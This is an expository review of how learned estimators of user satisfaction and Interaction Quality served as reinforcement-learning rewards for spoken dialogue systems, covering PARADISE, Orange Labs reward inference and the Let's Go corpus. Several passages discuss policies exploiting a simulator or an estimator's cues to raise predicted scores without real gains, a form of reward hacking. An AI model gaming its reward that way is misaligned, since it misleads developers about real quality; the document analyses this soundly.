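# Learned interaction-quality estimators as reward signals for spoken dialogue policies

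## Task success, user satisfaction and the need for a learned reward

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that people talk to, often by telephone, to do things like find a restaurant, check a bus time or hear their email. Its policy is the part that chooses what the system does next, such as asking a question or making an offer. Since the late 1990s researchers have trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Most of them based the reward on whether callers got the information they wanted. From about 2012 several groups instead trained a model to predict people's ratings of conversations and used its predictions as the reward. The best known of these quality estimators predicts Interaction Quality, a five-point score that experts gave to calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh.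 Developers now train large language models in a similar way, using a network called a reward model.

### One call

*Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) includes the transcript of a call to a system that finds restaurants in Cambridge, England. The caller opens with "international food". A speech recogniser turns the sound into guesses at the words, with a confidence value, and a semantic decoder turns the words into a form the program can use, in this case the food type "international". A belief tracker updates the system's estimate of what the caller wants. The estimate is a set of probabilities because recognisers often mishear people on the telephone, and the caller might have said "Italian". The policy uses these probabilities to pick an action from a short list of general types, such as request,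 confirm and inform, and here it picks confirm. A language generator puts the action into words, and a speech synthesiser says, "You are looking for a international venue right?"

The cycle then starts again. The caller repeats "international". The system asks for a price range, and the caller has no preference. The system asks the caller to confirm the food type a second time, and the caller says yes. It then asks which part of town, the caller says "center", and the system offers Bloomsbury Restaurant. The caller says thank you and goodbye. If a turn is one system utterance plus the reply to it, the call took six turns.

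### Training the policy

A designer could write rules for when to confirm and when to ask. Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with an estimate, Q(b, a), of the total reward the system can expect over the rest of the call if it takes action a while its belief about the caller is b. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), since the system has to act without ever seeing the caller's goal directly. One common algorithm, SARSA, corrects the estimate after every turn:

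Q(b, a) ← Q(b, a) + α [r + γ Q(b′, a′) − Q(b, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, b′ and a′ are the next belief and action, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and one made a turn later with more information. Over many calls, these corrections propagate a reward received only at the end of a call back to the earlier choices that led to it.

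According to Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, an earlier training method needed 100,000 to a million dialogues. Researchers could not collect that many from people, so they wrote user simulators, programs that play the caller. The simulator that Gašić and Young used has a goal, such as finding a certain kind of restaurant and getting its phone number, and an agenda of what it still has to say to reach that goal. An error model then corrupts some of the simulated caller's inputs to imitate speech recognition errors. The share of corrupted inputs is called the semantic error rate, and Ultes and colleagues trained policies at rates of 0%, 15% and 30%.

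GP-SARSA, the algorithm used in many of the Cambridge experiments, needs far fewer dialogues. It models Q as a Gaussian process, which gives every action in every belief state an expected value and a measure of uncertainty. A kernel function defines how similar two situations are, so what the algorithm learns in one also informs its estimates for similar ones. The policy draws a random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore keeps trying actions whose value is still uncertain, and explores less as the uncertainty shrinks. In simulation, Gašić and Young found that GP-SARSA needed about 10,000 dialogues to match what a gradient-based method achieved after 100,000. They also trained a policy on live calls, without a simulator, and about 1,000 calls were enough. Callers judged 96.8% of its test calls successful, compared with 93.5% for the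 better of the two GP-SARSA policies trained in simulation.

The other simulator-trained policy was trained on ten times as many dialogues, 100,000, and did slightly worse with people, with a success rate of 91.2%. Gašić and Young suspected that it had learned to exploit traits of the simulated caller that real callers lack. The standard errors on the two success rates are 1.4 and 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But it is reasonable to suspect the same problem in any policy trained against a substitute for people, including a learned reward.

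### The standard reward

Cambridge's usual reward was simple. With T for the number of turns,

R_TS = −T + 20 if the task succeeded, and −T otherwise.

A six-turn dialogue earns 14 points if it succeeds and −6 if it fails. The penalty of one point per turn keeps calls short, but it is small compared with the 20 points for success, so an extra confirmation increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

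The formula leaves out nearly everything else about a call. Ultes and colleagues print a second successful dialogue, from a policy trained on R_TS. The caller asks for expensive European food, and the system repeats its greeting. It then asks for the price range three times in a row, although the caller gave it in the first sentence, before it asks about the part of town and recommends a café. The call takes seven turns and earns 13 points, one fewer than the much smoother call for international food.

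Ultes and colleagues saw this as a reason to reward satisfaction instead. Callers decide whether to use a system again based on the whole experience. According to Ultes and colleagues, researchers had relied on task success because it correlates well with satisfaction. That correlation may well hold on average, but the two calls above show how much task success and satisfaction can diverge in individual calls.

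### Why real callers break the formula

A more practical defect of R_TS is that awarding the 20 points requires knowing what the caller wanted. A program can compare the outcome with the goal when the caller is a simulator, which stores its goal in memory, or a paid test caller, who is given a written task. It cannot do this for people who call for their own purposes, because their goals are not recorded.

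Even when the caller's task is written down, checking the dialogue against it can give a misleading result. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system finds one and gives the number, and the caller says thanks and hangs up without asking for the address. The call fails the objective check, but the caller rates it a success because he received everything he asked for.

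Su and colleagues point out that asking users, the obvious remedy, is difficult because real users are often unwilling to stay on the line to give feedback and recruited users frequently answer wrongly. An earlier experiment by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, reported in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), shows how inaccurate these answers can be. They recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to call a system that learned from their ratings. The recruits made 2,960 calls and ended each one by pressing 1 for success or 0 for failure. The experimenters knew the assigned tasks, so they could check whether the ratings were correct.

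| Policy | Calls | Incomplete tasks that callers rated successful | Completed tasks that callers rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 114 | 26% | 80% |
| Learning from live callers | 2,960 | 57% | 94% |
| Trained on a simulator | 466 | 68% | 94% |

When the system behaved senselessly, callers easily noticed that a dialogue had failed. Once it behaved sensibly, they found failure harder to spot and tended to rate the dialogue a success. This is a problem for learning because mistaken positive ratings become more common as the policy improves. The callers' ratings and the objective measures moved together until around the 1,500th call, then diverged. Gašić and colleagues also tested the effect of such errors in simulation. Giving the policy a wrong reward 30% of the time harmed it considerably more than corrupting the caller's input at rates of up to 50%.

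Two years later the group fixed this by training only on calls where the caller's verdict agreed with the objective check (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*). This left 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and learning went smoothly. But the filter requires a written task, so it can't be used with callers who don't have one. At the end of their 2014 paper, Gašić and Young acknowledged that asking users for a verdict would not be possible in real applications, and that ideally the system would compute its reward without users' conscious involvement.

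### PARADISE

An older method seemed to offer a way to do that. Marilyn Walker, then at AT&T, had looked for a reward before most dialogue researchers were using reinforcement learning. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) considers three simple candidates, user satisfaction, task completion and the caller's effort, and rejects each on its own. Making callers confirm every utterance adds effort and annoys them without necessarily getting more tasks done, and how much effort is reasonable depends on the task. Satisfaction alone ignores that a system has to help the caller complete something. She wanted a way to find out how the three relate.

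*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) introduced a general framework for evaluating dialogue systems. People carry out set tasks with a system and fill in a questionnaire on how satisfied they were. A linear regression then predicts their satisfaction from task success and from costs such as the number of utterances or repairs: Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ). Here κ measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, corrected for chance agreement, and the cᵢ are the costs. N puts these measures on a common scale, and the regression supplies the weights α and wᵢ. In the paper's worked example, on invented data for 16 callers, success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Once fitted, the formula can serve as a reward because it predicts satisfaction for new calls without a questionnaire. Walker used it that way in ELVIS, a system that read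 people their email over the phone. She trained it on 219 dialogues with 73 people, and in a small test with six new users (18 dialogues) the learned policy did significantly better than the exploratory one. Rieser and Lemon also used PARADISE to bring satisfaction into the reward in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation* (2008). They derived their function from Wizard-of-Oz dialogues, in which a hidden human plays the system, and tested whether it also captured the preferences of real users.

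Ultes (2019) notes in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* that PARADISE needs explicit information on task success, the κ in its formula, which is usually hard to obtain. Su and colleagues make the same complaint. This seems the more damaging of the two main objections. Developers need the questionnaire only once, while fitting the weights, but they need κ for every call that the policy learns from, so PARADISE brings back the problem of the unknown goal.

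The other objection is that the formula is linear, so each repair lowers the score by the same amount, whether it is the first or the tenth and whether or not the caller eventually gets an answer. Ultes and colleagues thought a non-linear relation might fit better. Walker and colleagues had already said in a footnote that the additive form was an assumption that future data might overturn. They also warned against applying a function fitted on one system to another. It is harder to say how much the linear form mattered in practice, since neither the worked example nor the ELVIS experiment compares it with an alternative.

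A quality estimator that learns from rated dialogues can avoid both difficulties. Its inputs can be data the system already records about every call, such as the recogniser's confidence or whether the system has just repeated its question, so nobody needs to know the caller's goal. The model can also take whatever form fits the ratings. However, the policy then trains on a prediction, which depends on cues, meaning inputs that affect the score and that the policy can influence. A policy exploits the estimator when it raises the estimated score without a matching rise in the quality that the estimator was trained to predict. For example, if repeated questions lower the estimated score, a policy might stop repeating them even when the system has misheard and should ask again.

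Researchers built these systems for bus information lines and restaurant guides, but two questions about them matter beyond those uses: how far they anticipated the reward models that now train language models, and whether anyone tested if policies learned to exploit the estimator's cues.

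## Reward functions inferred from expert scores at Orange Labs, 2012–2014

PARADISE turns satisfaction ratings into a formula for the whole call, whereas El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, used ratings to work out what each step of a call was worth. El Asri and Laroche worked at Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telecoms company Orange. The three started with dialogues that each had one overall score between −1 and 1, and looked for a reward to give the policy after every step so that the rewards added up to roughly that score. Rewards at each step can speed up learning, because the algorithm gets feedback that a call is going badly before the call ends.

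### The appointment line

The Orange Labs system booked technician visits for customers whose landline had failed. It came out of CLASSiC, a European research project on machine learning for dialogue systems, and worked like a flow chart with eight decision points. At one point the system asked the caller to propose a date, and at two others it told the caller that the date was free or taken. Unless the caller hung up early, the call finished at one of two further points, with or without an appointment. At each decision point, the policy chose only whether to speak in a neutral, calm or dynamic style. One alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, but El Asri and colleagues point out that there was no expert to copy because no human could say for certain which style is best.

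*DINASTI* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) describes a test of a later appointment system under the same protocol. The 385 callers, all Orange employees, had to imagine that it was Monday 12 July and their landline was dead. A web page showed them a calendar with their free slots in green, and they phoned the system to book one. After the call they filled in a questionnaire on the same page.

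In the 2012 paper's test, callers scored all 740 dialogues, although the abstract describes the scorers as experts. The callers gave an overall rating after a questionnaire like PARADISE's, so the inferred rewards reflect their opinions of their own calls.

### Reward shaping

The first of the paper's two algorithms estimates how promising each stage of a call is. It uses a small set of summary states: one for each decision point, except that the ending without an appointment has two, for shorter and longer calls. The value V(s) of a state is roughly the average score of the calls that passed through it, adjusted for discounting. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in value:

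R(s, s′) = γV(s′) − V(s)

Moving from waiting for a date to the "date is free" stage earns a positive reward if calls that reach the later stage tend to get better scores than calls still waiting. The first step also earns V(s₀), the average score of all calls. The algorithm learns a policy from these rewards, re-estimates the values under that policy, and repeats until the values stop changing.

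El Asri and colleagues give a warning about this design. When the rewards of a whole call are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel. For a call that ends in state s_T after T turns, the total is

γᵀ V(s_T)

Two calls of the same length that end in the same state therefore earn the same total, even if one caller had to repeat every sentence. Andrew Ng and colleagues had earlier proved that adding such differences to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the differences are the only reward, so the authors concede that the best policy would be random. To avoid this, they choose summary states so that the final state is a good indicator of how the call went. They split the ending without an appointment by call length, perhaps for this reason and at least with this effect.

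The discount γᵀ gives call length a small effect on the return, but not always in the right direction. If the final state has a negative value, a longer call has a return closer to zero, so prolonging a failed call reduces the penalty.

### Distance minimisation

The second algorithm skips the values and fits the rewards directly. It describes each step by features, gives each feature a weight, and picks the weights w that make the summed rewards as close as possible to the scores:

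minimise Σ (w·Φ(D) − P(D))²

The sum runs over the scored dialogues, P(D) is the score of dialogue D, and Φ(D) counts how often each feature occurs in it, with later occurrences discounted.

Suppose there are two features, "the system says the date is taken" and "the system books an appointment", and three scored calls. The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting.

| Call | Dates taken | Appointments booked | Caller's score | Fitted total |
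|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Setting the derivatives of the squared gap to zero gives two equations:

14w₁ + 4w₂ = −0.2
4w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.8

The solution is w₁ = −0.3 and w₂ = 1.0, so each unavailable date lowers the total by 0.3 points and a booking adds 1 point. The fitted totals differ from each score by 0.1, and no other pair of weights gives a smaller squared error. A policy can now receive a reward of −0.3 as soon as the system reports that a date is taken, although no caller rated that moment separately.

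In the real system, each possible transition between summary states was a feature. Some transitions always occurred together. For example, the system always returned to point 3 after decision point 5, so the scores could not be used to divide the credit between the step out and the step back. Many sets of weights therefore fit equally well, and the authors used Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights, to choose one.

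### How well the rewards matched the scores

El Asri and colleagues fitted both algorithms on 540 dialogues and tested them on the other 200. The summed rewards differed from the callers' scores by 0.31 on average with reward shaping and by 0.29 with distance minimisation. These errors are sizeable on a scale only two points wide. The paper doesn't report the error from giving every call the average score, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithms had learned.

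They also replaced the callers' scores with a formula based on task completion, silences, recognition failures and the number of turns. The average error dropped to 0.03 for reward shaping and 0.07 for distance minimisation. They noted that this test was easier because the features in the formula also described the states. This drop suggests that much of the error with real scores came from factors that the states did not include.

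The "booked" state did not distinguish the right appointment from a wrong one. Some callers accepted a slot other than the one they had planned and gave the call a very low score, but both algorithms gave these calls a high total because the system had registered a booking. The value of the "booked" state was an average over good and bad bookings, which also lowered the estimates for calls that had gone well. In the example above, a call with one unavailable date and a useless appointment would still get 0.7.

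Both algorithms also misjudged calls that the caller had cut short, until the researchers added a separate state for hang-ups. This works for booking appointments, where a hang-up nearly always means failure. They acknowledge that it would not work for an airline's phone line, where a caller might hang up because he has already heard the price he wanted.

In the 2012 paper, the authors did not train a policy on either reward. They considered whether a policy might learn to pursue a sub-task instead of finishing the call, but thought this unlikely because the largest rewards came at the end and the steps before it earned little or lost points. They based this argument on the size of the rewards, and testing it would have required training a policy.

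### Training on shaped rewards

They trained policies a year later, on a different system. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, used a restaurant guide that had to fill three slots: location, price range and type of food. The callers were simulated, and so were their scores. Each dialogue received

−3 × empty slots + 0.25 × correct slots − 0.75 × wrong slots − 0.015 × turns

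The researchers generated 600 dialogues with a system that acted at random, then trained one policy on the shaped reward and another on the reward from distance minimisation. They trained a third policy on the exact score, given only at the end of each dialogue, as Walker had done with ELVIS. They then used the same formula to score 200 new simulated dialogues with each policy.

| Reward used in training | Mean score (95% interval) | Turns | Confirmed slots | Wrong slots |
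|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Distance minimisation | 0.062 ± 0.10 | 7.72 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Exact score at the end | 0.007 ± 0.10 | 8.55 | 0.8 | 0.61 |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the formula, since none of the policies left a slot empty. The policy trained on shaped rewards took three or four more turns because it confirmed every slot, and it got fewer slots wrong. One wrong slot carries the same penalty as 67 extra turns, so the reduction in errors outweighed the longer dialogues.

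El Asri and colleagues conclude that rewards at every step lead to better policies, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the best and worst policies is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the result for distance minimisation could easily be due to chance. If the benefit of step-by-step rewards is faster learning, the gap should close with more data. With 2,300 dialogues, the end-of-dialogue policy rose to 0.04 while the policy trained with shaped rewards stayed at 0.13, so the gap narrowed only slightly.

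Distance minimisation predicted the scores better, but reward shaping produced the policy with the higher mean score. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, distance minimisation's ranking of the dialogues scored 0.84 against the formula's, and reward shaping's scored 0.81. The differences are too small to support a strong conclusion, but they are a reminder that testing an estimator on existing dialogues can't replace testing the policy trained on it.

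Unlike human scores, simulated scores come from a formula that defines quality exactly, so they can show whether a policy trained on an imperfect estimate is really better. However, the authors report only these true scores, not the totals that the inferred rewards gave to the same new dialogues. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the policies raised the estimates by more than the true scores.

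### When the system can't tell whether it succeeded

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2014), in *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, returned to the problem of the useless appointments, which a live system can't detect without seeing the caller's calendar. Task Completion Transfer Learning (TCTL) uses the known outcomes of test calls with assigned tasks to correct the reward for live calls.

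The method looks for final states that occur in both successful and failed calls and splits each into two, one for success and one for failure. It runs reward shaping and learns a policy with the split states, then does the same with the original ones. This produces two estimates of how good action a is in state s: Q⁺(s, a), which takes success into account, and Q(s, a), which does not. The difference between them corrects the shaped reward:

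R_TCTL(s, a, s′) = R(s, s′) + Q⁺(s, a) − Q(s, a)

Suppose a correct booking is worth 0.8 and a wrong one −0.7. In the test calls, the system asked for confirmation half the time. Bookings were correct in 90% of the calls where it asked and 50% of those where it didn't. If a single state covers both cases, every booking is assigned the average value, 0.35. Splitting that state gives an average value of 0.65 after a confirmation and 0.05 without one. TCTL therefore adds 0.30 to the reward for confirming and subtracts 0.30 from the reward for not asking. These adjustments are based on how often similar calls succeeded in the past, so they require no information about the current caller's goal.

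The test used 1,500 simulated restaurant dialogues and the 2013 scoring formula. Reward shaping alone reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the scores, and 0.86 when it included data on whether the task had succeeded. TCTL outperformed ordinary reward shaping once it had more than 300 training dialogues, and with 1,300 it reached 0.87, higher than even the version with task-success data. According to the paper, this was because that version distinguished only complete success from failure, while TCTL's corrections also helped to rank dialogues with one or two correct slots.

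A gain of 0.02 is small, though ordinary shaping left little room for improvement in this simulation. The 2014 paper tested only how well TCTL's reward predicted the formula's scores. The method learns two policies to calculate the corrections, but the authors left training and testing a policy on the final reward to future work.

### A follow-up with ratings from real callers

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied distance minimisation, under a new name, to appointment scheduling again. They proved that if scores are sums of step rewards plus random noise, the expected squared error of the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of scored dialogues. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, reported that the approach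 was robust to errors in an expert's scores. Neither result helps with the useless appointments of 2012, because that error was systematic and more calls of the same kind would not have removed it.

For the dialogue experiment, El Asri and colleagues used the 1,734 calls of the DINASTI test, which callers had rated from 1 to 10. They fitted a regression to predict the rating from the number of turns, recognition failures, recognition confidence and task completion. They then scored simulated dialogues with the regression, inferred a reward from those scores by distance minimisation, and trained a policy on that reward. They compared this policy with a handwritten one.

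| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Recognition failures | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Trained on the inferred reward (1,500 scored dialogues) | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here measures how well the chosen slot suited the caller and the system, with the system weighted half as much as the caller. The trained policy made calls shorter at the expense of about a tenth of task completion, and the predicted rating rose by 0.18 points. The authors consider this a better compromise, since callers are known to dislike long calls.

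Real callers may well rate the new policy higher too, but none of them tried it. The regression that supplied the training scores was also used to evaluate the result. It was trained on calls in which the caller and the system had exactly one free slot in common, while the simulated caller would accept any of five. A higher predicted rating with lower task completion could reflect a real improvement or a policy exploiting the estimator, and only new ratings could have shown which.

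## The Interaction Quality labels and the estimator trained on them

El Asri and colleagues had one score per call and had to infer what each step contributed to it. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (2011), Schmitt, Schatz and Minker of Ulm University in Germany instead asked people to score every turn. They wanted a system to detect when a call was going badly, while it could still change its approach or pass the caller to a human operator. PARADISE can't do this because it rates only whole calls. The group named their measure Interaction Quality (IQ) and trained an estimator to predict it from automatically logged data. The idea of training a policy on the predictions came later.

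### The calls and the rating rules

Carnegie Mellon University ran Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information line. The callers were members of the public, so nobody had a record of their goals. Schmitt and colleagues took 200 calls from 2006, with 4,885 turns, each made up of a system prompt and the caller's reply, if any. *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go* (Schmitt, Ultes and Minker, 2012) describes this collection, which researchers call the LEGO corpus.

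In one of the calls, a caller asks for the 28X bus and the system asks whether "the 56C" is correct. It then asks three times about a departure at 11 p.m., a time the caller has not mentioned. After about 30 turns, the system has recorded the airport as both the start and end of the trip. It tells the caller that these are the same stop, and the caller hangs up a few turns later.

Three advanced students of computer science and engineering scored every turn from 5 down to 1. Their guidelines told them to take the caller's point of view as objectively as possible. The main rules were:

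- The score covers the call up to that turn, so a call that has gone badly for a long time should recover slowly.
- Every call starts at 5, and the caller's first input also gets a 5.
- The score normally changes by at most one point per turn. It can fall by two if the caller suddenly becomes frustrated, or straight to 1 if the call collapses.
- It can rise by two if callers realise that they caused the problem themselves and fix it by changing their approach.
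- Anger doesn't have to lower the score. The rater should work out whether the dialogue caused it.
- If the system replies that a request is out of scope, the rater can still treat the task as completed.

These rules tie the score to the length of the call. A score that drops one point per turn takes four turns to fall from 5 to 1, so a call that ends early will usually keep a high score unless it deteriorates quickly. Schmitt and colleagues noted that, for this reason, low scores become more likely as a call goes on.

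The names of the scores also changed over time. In the 2011 guidelines, the scores ran from "excellent" to "bad", with 3 as "fair". In later papers from the group, they ran from "satisfied" to "extremely unsatisfied", with 3 as "unsatisfied". The scores can be used to rank two moments, but it is unclear how satisfied a caller at 3 is supposed to be.

### How far the raters agreed

Schmitt and colleagues wrote the guidelines because an earlier study by Higashinaka and colleagues had found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32 between raters. With the guidelines, the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.72. Agreement on the exact score was much lower. A common measure of it is Cohen's kappa:

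κ = (p₀ − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p₀ is the share of turns that two raters scored the same, and p_c is the share expected by chance. The average κ was 0.31. *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* (Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues, 2015) reports 0.54 for the same ratings, using a version of κ that counts small disagreements less than large ones. The raters thus largely agreed on which turns were better or worse, but often gave them different scores. One rater gave the lowest score less than half as often as either of the others.

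All three raters gave different scores on 21% of turns, which ruled out a majority vote, so the label is the median of the three scores. If the raters give 5, 2 and 2, the median is 2, while the mean is 3, which none of them chose. A single rater's score matched the median 70% of the time and the rounded mean 61% of the time.

Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues later added 201 calls from 2007, with 4,753 turns, which brought the public corpus to 401 calls and 9,638 turns. Three raters followed the same guidelines and agreed about as well as before. However, about 69% of the new turns have a label of 5, compared with 29% of the old ones, and the average label rose from 3.39 to 4.46. Ultes and colleagues suggest that Let's Go had improved. More lenient raters would produce the same shift, and the paper doesn't test for this, for example by having the raters of the 2007 calls score some of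 the 2006 calls.

### Why experts replaced users

Experts rated the calls instead of the callers, for two reasons. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that callers would have to press a button or say a number after every turn, which would disrupt the call, make it longer and more expensive, and perhaps put people off calling again. Schmitt and colleagues add that users' ratings vary a lot from person to person and also reflect things like the synthetic voice or a general dislike of talking to machines. They expected experts to ignore these and judge only the dialogue. Since satisfaction is something the user feels, they called what the experts rated "Interaction Quality" instead.

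The researchers acknowledged that it still had to be tested whether expert scores track users' real satisfaction. They tested this in a laboratory, where 38 people made 128 calls to Let's Go, with 2,897 turns, and rated their own satisfaction during the calls. Experts rated the same calls. The 2013 paper reports a rank correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of ratings and a weighted κ of 0.5, and a 2015 journal article by Schmitt and Ultes gives the same correlation. The two sets also differed significantly on a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than the other's.

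A correlation of 0.66 means that one ranking accounts for about 44% of the variation in the other. Some of this agreement may come from the set-up, since both kinds of rating started at 5 in every call and could only go down at first. Two people who disagreed about what went wrong in a call could therefore still produce fairly similar ratings.

Ultes and colleagues also trained five kinds of classifier on the expert ratings and tested them on the users' ratings. All five got an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.34 or 0.35, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the same score. When the same classifiers were trained on the users' ratings, UAR ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. The rank correlations were much closer, at 0.55 to 0.60 for training on expert ratings and 0.48 to 0.61 for training on user ratings. So expert labels seem to be nearly as good as user labels for predicting whether a caller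 is more satisfied at one moment than at another, but worse for predicting the exact rating.

The paper recommends expert ratings in general because they are cheaper and similar enough. They are reasonable for noticing that a call is going wrong, but an expert working from a recording can't know which stop the caller had in mind, whether the bus times were right, or whether the caller hung up because he had heard enough or had given up. In the airport call, the caller says yes when asked whether he is leaving from the airport. This would have sounded like progress if he hadn't earlier said "going to airport", which is the only way a listener can tell that the confirmation is a mistake.

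If a Let's Go caller accepts the wrong stop without noticing, the call sounds smooth and an expert may well give it a 5. This is a harder form of the useless appointment problem from Orange Labs, where callers knew about the mistake and gave low scores.

### The 16 interaction parameters

Schmitt and colleagues started with 52 inputs, some of which needed human annotation. The version of the estimator that Ultes and colleagues used as a reward in 2017 has 16 inputs, all of which the system can compute automatically and without information specific to buses.

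| Level | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Single exchange (5) | whether the recogniser succeeded, found no match or got no input; its confidence; whether the system repeated its previous question; whether it made a statement or asked a question; whether it asked for confirmation |
| Last three exchanges (5) | average recognition confidence; number of successful recognitions; number of rejected inputs; number of repeated questions; number of questions |
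| Whole dialogue so far (6) | number of exchanges; average recognition confidence; number and share of successful recognitions; number and share of rejected inputs |

If the recogniser succeeds on the first two turns of a call, rejects the next two inputs and succeeds on the fifth, the single-exchange parameters at the fifth turn show a success. The parameters for the last three turns show one success and two rejections, and those for the whole call show a 60% success rate. The estimator can therefore distinguish a call that has just recovered from one that never had trouble, much as the guidelines asked the raters to do.

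None of the 16 parameters shows whether the information the caller received was correct. A successful recognition means only that the recogniser accepted an interpretation of what the caller said. If it mistakes "28X" for "56C" with high confidence, the parameters look the same as they would for a correct recognition. The mistake can show up later only if the caller notices and objects, and the system has to ask again.

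Ten of the parameters describe the recogniser's results, and one is the length of the call. The other five depend directly on whether the policy repeats a question, asks rather than states, or asks for confirmation. The policy can also affect the recogniser's results indirectly, for example by asking questions with short, predictable answers. All of these can therefore serve as cues.

In 2011 the recogniser's results were the most useful inputs. On their own they gave a UAR of 0.61, compared with 0.43 for information about the system's actions. The most informative input was the number of rejections so far. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that recognition errors probably influenced the raters too. Hand-added labels for the caller's anger brought no clear improvement, perhaps because callers were very angry in only 5% of turns. In the 2015 analysis of the same 200 calls, however, information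 about the system's actions did slightly better than the recogniser's results.

Heavy dependence on the recogniser is also a practical weakness. Ling and Yao (2020), in *IQ-Net*, object that confidence scores can shift considerably between recogniser versions. They consider such inputs very unreliable at a company like Amazon, where many teams keep updating different parts of the system.

### The support vector machine

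The estimator is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. It treats each turn as a point x, with one coordinate for each parameter, and calculates

w·x + b

The turn belongs to one group if the result is positive and to the other otherwise. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that maximize the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples.

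In an invented example with two parameters, the number of rejections has a weight of −1, the average confidence has a weight of 4, and b = 0. A turn with three rejections and a confidence of 0.5 gets −3 + 2 = −1 and goes into the low-quality group. A turn with one rejection and a confidence of 0.8 gets −1 + 3.2 = 2.2 and goes into the high-quality group. The estimator chooses among five scores by combining several such two-way decisions, typically one for each score against all the others.

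Schmitt and colleagues compared the SVM with linear regression, the method behind PARADISE. The regression reached a UAR of 0.46 and the best SVM 0.63, which they took as evidence that the relation between the parameters and IQ is not linear. However, their SVM used a linear kernel, so each of its boundaries is also flat. The SVM may have done better because it had separate weights for each score, or because it learned to pick the right category while the regression minimised squared error. Schmitt and colleagues also pointed to contradictory weights in the regression, such as a positive weight for the number of system turns and a negative one for the number of user turns. But regressions often produce such weights when two inputs are nearly the same, even if the true relation is linear.

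### Measuring accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when some scores are much more common than others. If eight of ten turns are labelled 5 and two are labelled 1, an estimator that always predicts 5 is right 80% of the time but never detects a bad call. UAR is the share of correct predictions for each score, averaged over the scores. Here the shares are 100% for score 5 and 0% for score 1, so the UAR is 0.50. With five scores, always predicting the same one gives a UAR of 0.20.

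UAR counts all errors equally, whether the estimator predicts 4 or 1 for a turn labelled 5. For a reward, an error of one point matters much less than an error of four, so Ultes and colleagues also reported the share of predictions within one point of the label. Schmitt and colleagues published the full breakdown of predictions for their 2011 SVM, which used 20 automatic parameters, so both measures can be calculated for each score.

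| Label | Turns | Predicted exactly | Predicted within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 87% | 97% |
| 4 | 719 | 65% | 95% |
| 3 | 445 | 52% | 84% |
| 2 | 218 | 41% | 76% |
| 1 | 264 | 64% | 77% |

The UAR, 0.62, is the average of the exact column. Over all turns, 90% of predictions were within one point, but this figure mostly reflects the good turns, which are more common. When the label was 1 or 2, the estimator was off by two points or more almost a quarter of the time, and it gave a 4 or 5 to 24 of the 264 turns with the lowest label. Schmitt and colleagues advised against using the estimator in a live system yet because it did not identify low scores reliably enough.

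The later SVM with 16 parameters had a UAR of 0.55, and 89% of its predictions were within one point of the label. The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because an estimator that always predicted 4 would be within one point for 73% of turns in the 2006 calls.

### Comparison with other estimators

Several groups tried other methods on the same 200 calls. El Asri and colleagues used ordinal regression, which accounts for the order of the scores. A two-level SVM uses a second classifier to correct the errors of the first. A hybrid hidden Markov model treats quality as a hidden state that changes from turn to turn. In *Interaction Quality Estimation Using Long Short-Term Memories*, Rach, Minker and Ultes (2017) trained a recurrent neural network, which processes the turns in order and learns what information to retain.

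| Estimator | UAR | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with 16 parameters | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.55 | not given |
| Two-level SVM | 0.53 | not given |
| Hybrid hidden Markov model | 0.51 | not given |
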